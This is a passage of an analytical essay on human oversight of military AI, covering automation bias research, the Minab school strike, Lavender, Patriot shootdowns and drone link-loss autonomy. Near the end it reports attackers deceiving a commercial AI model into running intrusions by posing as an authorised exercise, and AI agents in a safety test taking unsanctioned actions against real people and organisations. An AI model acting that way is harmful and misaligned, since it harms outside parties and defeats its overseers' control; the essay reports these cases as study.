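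Automating the steps around a decision can also leave people more time to make it. If AI cut the time needed to form a track from 8 seconds to 4, the crew would have between 5 and 6 seconds against the faster missile. That is more than three times as long as before, but still not comfortable.

Extra crews can divide the work, with five operators sharing 20 drones, but they don't give an operator who has 2 seconds to make a decision any more time. They also need a quick way to divide the targets, or two of them may shoot at the same drone while another gets through.

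Earlier authorisation, such as an automatic-fire rule in Aegis, works even when the other remedies fail. A captain who writes the rule before entering a dangerous strait has hours to consider airliners and friendly aircraft, few of which resemble a missile flying at 850 metres a second just above the waves. Annett is partly right, because the system will launch without anyone approving the shot. But the captain has limited the rule to a kind of target for which a mistake is unlikely and waiting would probably be fatal. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a slow drone that could belong to a fisherman, or to any planned strike.

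## When does human approval become a formality?

For most planned strikes, armed forces require a person to approve the target before anyone launches a weapon. The approval is a real decision only if the approver could find out that the target is wrong and then refuse it. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the people who built the software, chose its data and set its limits have in effect made the decision.

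### From data to approval

In an imaginary city of 10,000 buildings, 100 contain rockets, and an air force wants to find them. Its software combines drone video, phone signals and old intelligence files to score how likely each building is to contain rockets. A commander sets the score at which a building goes on the target list. If that score is high, the list might have 100 buildings, of which 80 contain rockets. If it is lower, the list might have 400, of which 95 do. The longer list includes nearly all the buildings with rockets, but it also includes 305 without them, instead of 20.

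An officer who approves targets one at a time may see each as a photograph of a building labelled "rocket store", without knowing which threshold the commander chose. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders must understand how the model arrived at the target and its certainty. They should also seek confirmation from another kind of intelligence, such as a human source, unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent.

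Other people have also narrowed the officer's choice before she sees the list. Someone chose the software's input files, and engineers decided what it would treat as a sign of rockets. She can reject a building on the list, but she has no reason to look at one that fell just below the threshold. Working from the list also means accepting that bombing rocket stores is the right thing to do today. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing sensing, targeting and parts of judgment deeper into the system.

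Human staffs have always narrowed a commander's choices too, but a commander who doubted a target could phone the analyst who had proposed it and ask how he knew. When software proposes the target, there may be no analyst who looked at it, and the software's score may come with no explanation that an officer could question.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. Officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the findings comes from unnamed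 officials involved in the investigation who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American targeting data still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. At least one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed into the main targeting database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

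In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

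Defense Secretary Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. His cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. The team might also have missed the error, but it would have been checking for civilians, which was not the main concern of the people building the target list.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that AI chose to attack the school. The false classification was years old, and people had failed to correct it. The officials say AI's role was narrower, in that staff relied on Maven for a check that nobody had established it would make. This account rests on strong reporting, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States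 had not taken every practicable step to check whether the site was a lawful target.

### Do people accept what the software recommends?

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the officials are right about Minab, the staff made an error of omission. People can also reject a machine's advice despite having good evidence that it is reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

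Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more.

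Those participants were civilians. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had been to university. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had ten or seven seconds for each picture, some of which hid part of the aircraft. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice would be right.

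On the easier pictures, participants could check the advice for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because only about half the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

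The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, because the figure seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials if none were excluded, and the paper counts 516.

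Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testing is a good reason to trust a real system, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it swayed the cadets without helping them. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could mislead even careful officers.

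In a newer study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

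This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever AI recommends, but it doesn't show that they would catch a bad target. Participants could have been more wary of software than of colleagues and still approved most of the mistakes from both. According to the abstract, detailed explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but they also made people more willing to accept the software's targets, which is an improvement only if the targets are right.

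Evidence about more senior officers is more limited. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey recorded what they said they would trust, and an officer who says they would be cautious may act differently at the end of a night shift.

Survey tasks differ from combat in ways that could hide automation bias. The West Point cadets volunteered, spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and no commander was pressing them to produce large numbers of targets overnight. About half the advice they received was wrong, whereas operators of a good system may see only correct advice for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which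 found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experience with a good system may therefore reduce some of the caution that short experiments detect.

The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could only change an answer after receiving advice. They never had to notice a problem the adviser had not mentioned, whereas someone at Central Command would have had to do so to save the school.

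### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The best-known claim that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, Israeli software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about twenty seconds on each target and compared his role to a stamp of approval. According to *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*, an article on the news site This is Beirut, several people reported approving targets within seconds and changing few, if any. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) reports that Lavender helped produce a list of 37,000 potential targets during the first weeks of the war.

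The Israeli army rejected +972's account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise calls it a founding principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

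Outside experts disagree about what happened in practice. David Kovar, an AI and cybersecurity specialist with Pentagon contracts, claimed in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check whether targets were legitimate. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

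The army's principle and the officer's account are compatible, because a commander can make the final decision in twenty seconds. The army and the officer disagree about whether anyone independently examined the target first. Only the army's records could settle that, and it has not published them. An anonymous officer's estimate of how long he took is weaker evidence than a log, but he was describing his own work, and in unflattering terms.

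If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came before any individual approval, when commanders chose how much uncertainty to accept. +972 reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it. Being on the list did not by itself lead to an attack, but the approvers were the main safeguard for these people.

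Checking each of 37,000 people for twenty seconds would take about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours apiece for 100 officers. An army of Israel's size could have found 100 officers to do this. If the twenty-second account is accurate, commanders probably preferred to launch more attacks sooner rather than spend longer checking each person.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

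People who take a decision seriously can still get it wrong if they have a false picture of what is happening or misread a true one. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification in favor of its own wrong judgment.

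That account is probably too simple. A sailor had reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, so its officers already expected an attack, and false reports that the aircraft was descending matched their fears. The captain had the authority to hold fire, and the ship's system contained the correct data, but the people around him gave him incorrect information.

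The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The crew mistook an American F/A-18 for another cruise missile and shot it down as it came in to land. Both people aboard ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

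The Navy's investigation into how USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 described a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The system that identifies friendly aircraft by their transponders had broken down repeatedly, and the people on watch didn't know it was down. The data link for sharing aircraft positions kept dropping out. The crew kept the main radar's coverage reduced until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land. People on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

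Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They wrote that he had a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged that he could have known about the faulty equipment and the crew's weaknesses, and allowed for both. The identification fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis.

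The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the ship. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting, when a superior seems about to make a mistake. A captain who misunderstands the situation depends on it because he has no reason of his own to doubt what he sees.

### What an approver needs

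A person who approves targets needs time, independent information, competence, freedom to refuse and a manageable number of cases. The time must be long enough for the checks that could expose a mistake. For the school in Minab, that would have meant opening a recent satellite image and looking for signs of civilians. Someone who knew what to look for could probably do this in minutes, though not in twenty seconds.

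Independent information matters at least as much as time to review. Suppose 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong. An approver who checks each one against fresh evidence and catches nine in ten errors lets through errors in only 0.5 per cent of cases. If she consults the same database as the software, she may miss every error that came from the database, such as one caused by an outdated file, however long she looks.

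The approver must also be able to judge targets and recognise the software's typical mistakes. The West Point cadets classified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to overrule an adviser. But practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of the cadets' advantage. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training in AI and decision-making helped, though they could not prove it from this experiment.

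An officer who has a "reject" button may still not be free to refuse. Before the attack on Iran, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and the first day's list had more than a thousand targets. An officer who stopped to recheck a target would have been delaying the start of a war. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo puts similar pressure on cautious officials by requiring them to explain a refusal in writing. People are more likely to refuse when their superiors expect some refusals and when nobody has to defend an honest refusal that turns out to be mistaken.

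Human approval can become a formality when there are too many cases, partly because each one gets less time and partly because repetition dulls attention. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an approver may go for days without finding a mistake, and each uneventful check makes checking seem more like a waste of time.

A log showing that a named officer approved every target doesn't prove that these conditions hold. The refusal rate is better evidence if somebody also audits the targets. Without an audit, a low rate could result from either careless officers or excellent software. Suppose an audit finds that 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, and the officers refused 1 per cent of all recommendations. Even if every refusal was justified, they approved four out of five wrong targets. In training, an army could mix known false targets into the queue and count how many the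 officers catch.

### Are people any better without AI?

People also attack the wrong targets when they identify targets themselves. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and decided that its driver, an aid worker, was preparing a bombing. They had far more time than an approver has in a fast campaign, but they interpreted each new observation to fit what they already believed.

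Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human judgment about targets is not inherently better than an algorithm's. It calls late human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. That seems right for an officer who first sees a target seconds before launch, but it applies much less to Minab, where people had years to correct the file.

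No army appears to have published error rates that compare people, software and the two together on the same real targets. A fair comparison would require someone to establish afterwards what each target really was, including those that people or software had rejected. The West Point and Israeli experiments measured how people respond to advice, so they can't show which of the three would make the fewest mistakes. Software may well be better at some tasks, such as comparing thousands of satellite pictures for changes, but it has no comparable record of judging whether a changed building has become a school or a barracks.

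Software with a lower error rate than people can still cause more mistaken attacks in total, because it generates more targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At hypothetical error rates of 10 per cent for the staff and 5 per cent for the system, the staff would produce 10 false targets a year and the system more than 900. Shereshevsky also worries about the correct targets. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows because they could not find them all, and AI removes that limit.

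A commander could keep the number of attacks the same and use the software to choose them better, and the lower error rate would then save lives. AI can also look for reasons to reject a target. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Some of Central Command's staff had wrongly expected such warnings in February. Staff would now be right to expect them, but this would also give them a new reason to stop checking for problems themselves.

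## When can a supervising human still stop an attack?

A human on the loop supervises attacks without approving each one. To stop a bad attack, the human has to notice it, decide to intervene and get the order to the weapon while the weapon can still abort.

### The arithmetic of a veto

A supervisor can stop an attack only if

display time + noticing time + understanding time + deciding time + transmission time < veto window

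Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, strikes 20 seconds after choosing a target. Its choice takes 2 seconds to appear on the supervisor's screen, and she takes 4 seconds to notice it. She needs 8 seconds to understand what she sees and decide what to do, and her order takes 1 second to reach the drone. The total is 15 seconds, so she can stop the attack with 5 seconds to spare.

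If two drones choose targets at the same moment, she can think about only one at a time, so the other waits 8 seconds longer. Her order to that drone would arrive after 23 seconds, 3 seconds after it had struck. Stopping *n* simultaneous attacks takes 7 + 8*n* seconds, so she could stop six only if the drones took more than 55 seconds to strike.

Spacing out the attacks helps. If the other drone had chosen its target 4 seconds later, the supervisor's order would have arrived 19 seconds after that choice, just in time. A button that stops every drone at once would also help, because she would have to make only one decision, but it would call off the good attacks along with the bad one.

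Her 5 spare seconds may also not be enough. A drone in a steep dive may be unable to turn away during its last 3 seconds, which would leave her only 2 to spare. If she were looking at another screen and took 10 seconds to notice the alert, her order would come too late. Engineers can speed up the display and the radio link, but they have much less influence over how quickly a bored person notices an alert.

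### Long watches and sudden takeovers

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention on long watches since the Second World War, when radar operators on British patrol aircraft were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. In results he published in 1948, they missed roughly 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in the later half hours of a two-hour watch. The jumps came about a dozen times every half hour, whereas someone supervising a reliable weapon may wait months for a mistake.

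A supervisor who notices an alert may still not understand it. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a computer adviser for a navigation task and then took it away. Participants who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to make the next decision themselves. They had seen much the same information as other participants but understood less of what it meant.

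Research on automated cars has found similar results. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from the automation. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover during the experiment, and when the alert was a sound or vibration. They took over more slowly when they were holding a phone. Weapon designers can use most of these findings, although a weapon's supervisor, unlike a driver, usually sees the scene only on a screen.

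American safety regulators reported in 2024 on 467 crashes on real roads involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers while the driver supervises. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Because the regulators were studying crashes, their figures don't measure how often drivers stepped in successfully.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people cannot reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Crews have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and they lose skills they seldom use. Yet they must intervene in the rare, confusing cases that demand the most expertise. Automation can therefore increase the training a crew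 needs, and simulators help only partly because extreme situations are hard to train for. Hawley relies on older research and his decades of watching the US Army make these mistakes, rather than on a new experiment.

Annett and Giordano also consider passive monitoring insufficient. They want set points at which a supervisor must review what the system is doing. These reviews would probably help on a long patrol, although Annett and Giordano don't test this. In a 20-second attack, there is hardly time for one review.

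### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no answer. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

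The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a series of causes that began long before that night. Patriot's software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types in use around the world instead of those Iraq had, and a Tornado descending towards its runway met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

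The crew had about one minute to decide, three times as long as the veto window in the loitering-munition example. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

It is not entirely clear whether the crew ordered the launch or failed to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence says the crew fired the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

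After losing the Tornado, commanders let crews leave Patriot in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a second look before firing.

On 2 April the safeguard failed. Interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,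 who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

That officer had removed the human veto while believing he still had it. Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight, so the crew still had a short time after launch to stop the attack. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board had judged with hindsight.

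The investigations also disagree about the crews. US Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its public summary did not explain how. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the command took more than 20 months to release the findings. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be right if everyday practice had drifted from the written procedures, but the published findings lack the detail needed to tell.

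The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 batteries monitoring the airspace, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

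The board blamed poor IFF, which had already failed in many exercises, and weak links between air-defence systems that left a battery "very much alone". It also blamed the way Patriot operated, as a largely automatic system whose crews were trained to trust it. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with new software, displays and training.

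Hawley had been warning the Army about this since 1992. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the apparent success made the Army complacent. It gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

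Patriot's design also made the crews' job harder. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, because the Army had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. The article argues that soldiers usually see military software too late to change its basic design.

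After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask. Hawley writes that this restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily Iraq fired no more missiles. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

The Army later added more checks before launch and used cases like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board wanted, doesn't seem to have been enough without the time to make them experts.

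### What should a weapon do when the link fails?

Even a supervisor with perfect judgment can't stop an attack if her order doesn't reach the weapon. If jamming, distance or a hill cuts the link, no veto window is long enough, so someone has to decide in advance what the weapon will do without contact.

| Behaviour after losing the link | What the commander gains | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
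| Continue the attack | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake, even if civilians arrive |
| Hold, circling until the link returns | The supervisor may get her veto back | The drone uses up its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down |
| Return or land | No attack takes place without a supervisor | One jammer can defeat every drone, and an armed drone flying home may endanger its own side or lead the enemy to its crew |

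An army facing heavy jamming has an obvious reason to set its drones to continue an attack when they lose contact with their operators. But if soldiers defending a town jam those drones, they may cut off the only person who could have seen that one was diving towards a bus and called off the attack.

The commander can also make the drone's behaviour depend on when the link fails. In the example, the supervisor needs 15 seconds to stop an attack. If the link fails 17 seconds after the drone chooses a target, she has already had time to stop it, so letting the drone continue takes little control away from her. She might have missed the alert, but she would then have missed it with a working link too. If the link fails after 5 seconds, she has not yet noticed the alert, so the drone should break off.

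It also matters whether a person chose the target before the link failed. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep chasing a target after losing the link, but operators mostly flew them until the final dive, according to Just Security. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue without a signal.

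Russia does the same with Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300. The operator locks on to a target, and a camera and simple software steer the drone into it even if the link fails, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not identify it. If the target drove behind a house and another vehicle came out, the drone might follow the wrong one. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, but nobody has published how many finished their attacks without a link.

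If a human chose the drone's target, losing the link removes the human's ability to veto the attack but does not undo the original choice. No human has chosen the target or had a chance to veto the attack when a drone keeps looking for new targets by itself.

### How strong is the evidence on the V2U?

Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a drone of that kind. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) more cautiously called the drone a significant step if the Ukrainian reports were true.

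The wreckage is better evidence than the description. In it, Ukrainian specialists found a neural network trained to detect objects and an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run image recognition. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 also carried modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other outside link, according to CSIS. Nobody could have supervised these later drones after launch, whatever their software could do.

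In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets. But a human operator might have been involved, because the drones still had modems then, before the June and July recoveries. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, an operator can fly the V2U by video.

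The same doubt applies to reports from September 2025 that V2Us had injured people at a market. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists them as an AI incident, but the entry relies on press stories and does not examine the drones. If the drones did choose the market themselves, their software may have been unable to tell it from a military target. Calibre Defence considers howitzers and armoured vehicles fairly easy for a drone to recognise, but both armies also drive to the front in civilian vehicles, which are much harder to distinguish from those civilians are using.

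The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* holds that drones with machine learning still generally need some communication and an operator to identify a target. That fits most of what Ukraine is known to use. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian AI as helping with particular functions, such as recognising targets and navigating the last stretch, rather than as fully autonomous. Litnarovych's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* reports a pro-war Russian channel's claim that Ukrainian drones now steer themselves towards human faces, but notes that nobody has independently verified it.

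| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya can finish an attack after losing its link | Technical accounts of a mass-produced drone | Fairly strong |
| Late-2025 V2Us had no link to an operator | Wreckage that Ukrainian specialists examined | Fairly strong, though it comes from one side in the war |
| The V2U chooses its own targets | Onboard computer and software, reported behaviour | Probable for the versions without a modem |
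| V2Us coordinate by recognising marks on each other's wings | Pictures of the drones in flight | Weak, and CSIS calls it an inference |
| Ukrainian drones steer towards faces | One Russian military channel | Very weak |

Analysts have also mistaken human control for autonomy. A video of a Russian Lancet drone hitting a Ukrainian sea drone seemed to show software guiding the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the flight path told CSIS that an operator had more likely steered the Lancet.

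### Missile defence over open water

Human supervision is most likely to work on a warship defending itself against missiles far from shore. Little else looks like a missile skimming the waves, few bystanders are nearby, and a ship's close-range gun can reach only a mile or two. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues against leaving ground combat to machines but accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean. On a street, he argues, somebody still has to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, injured or planting a bomb.

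Even at sea, the crew can't veto each burst of fire. The missile that came within a nautical mile of the USS Gravely was then about six seconds from the ship, and the supervisor in the example needs 15 seconds to stop an attack. But the crew can control when the gun is in automatic mode. The captain can switch it on as the ship enters range of enemy missiles and switch it off before a helicopter lands. The captain can take minutes to decide, and the decision depends on things the crew is likely to know, such as where its own aircraft are. The crew also has to stay alert only while the danger lasts.

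Despite his pessimism, Hawley supports high automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause a disaster by holding it back until the attack overwhelms them.

Accidents still happen in these favourable conditions, usually because other friendly forces are nearby. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Navies have not published how often such guns fire by mistake, and a few known accidents are not enough to estimate an error rate. In both cases, the people in charge could have reduced the danger beforehand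 by keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of the gun's range or by leaving it switched off until they had moved away.

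## Can AI-enabled forces do what no commander ordered?

When the Jarrett's gun hit the Missouri, it was failing at the task its crew had given it, shooting down missiles. Patriot malfunctioned in a similar way in 2003, when it tracked a missile that did not exist. An enemy can also cause a wrong attack by deceiving a system. In 2025, state-linked attackers got a commercial AI model to do most of the work of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by falsely presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise, as Burak Oktenli recounts in a Modern War Institute article.

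An AI-enabled force can go beyond its orders even without a malfunction or enemy interference. A system may pursue its task by means nobody authorised, or take a series of permitted steps that add up to something its commander would have forbidden. Two opposing automated forces may respond to each other until they are fighting on a scale neither commander chose.

### Agents that exceed their task

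The clearest recent cases involve general AI agents rather than weapons. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

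AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that nobody had specifically told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have led the agents to try unusual approaches. AISI says the actions did no real-world harm.

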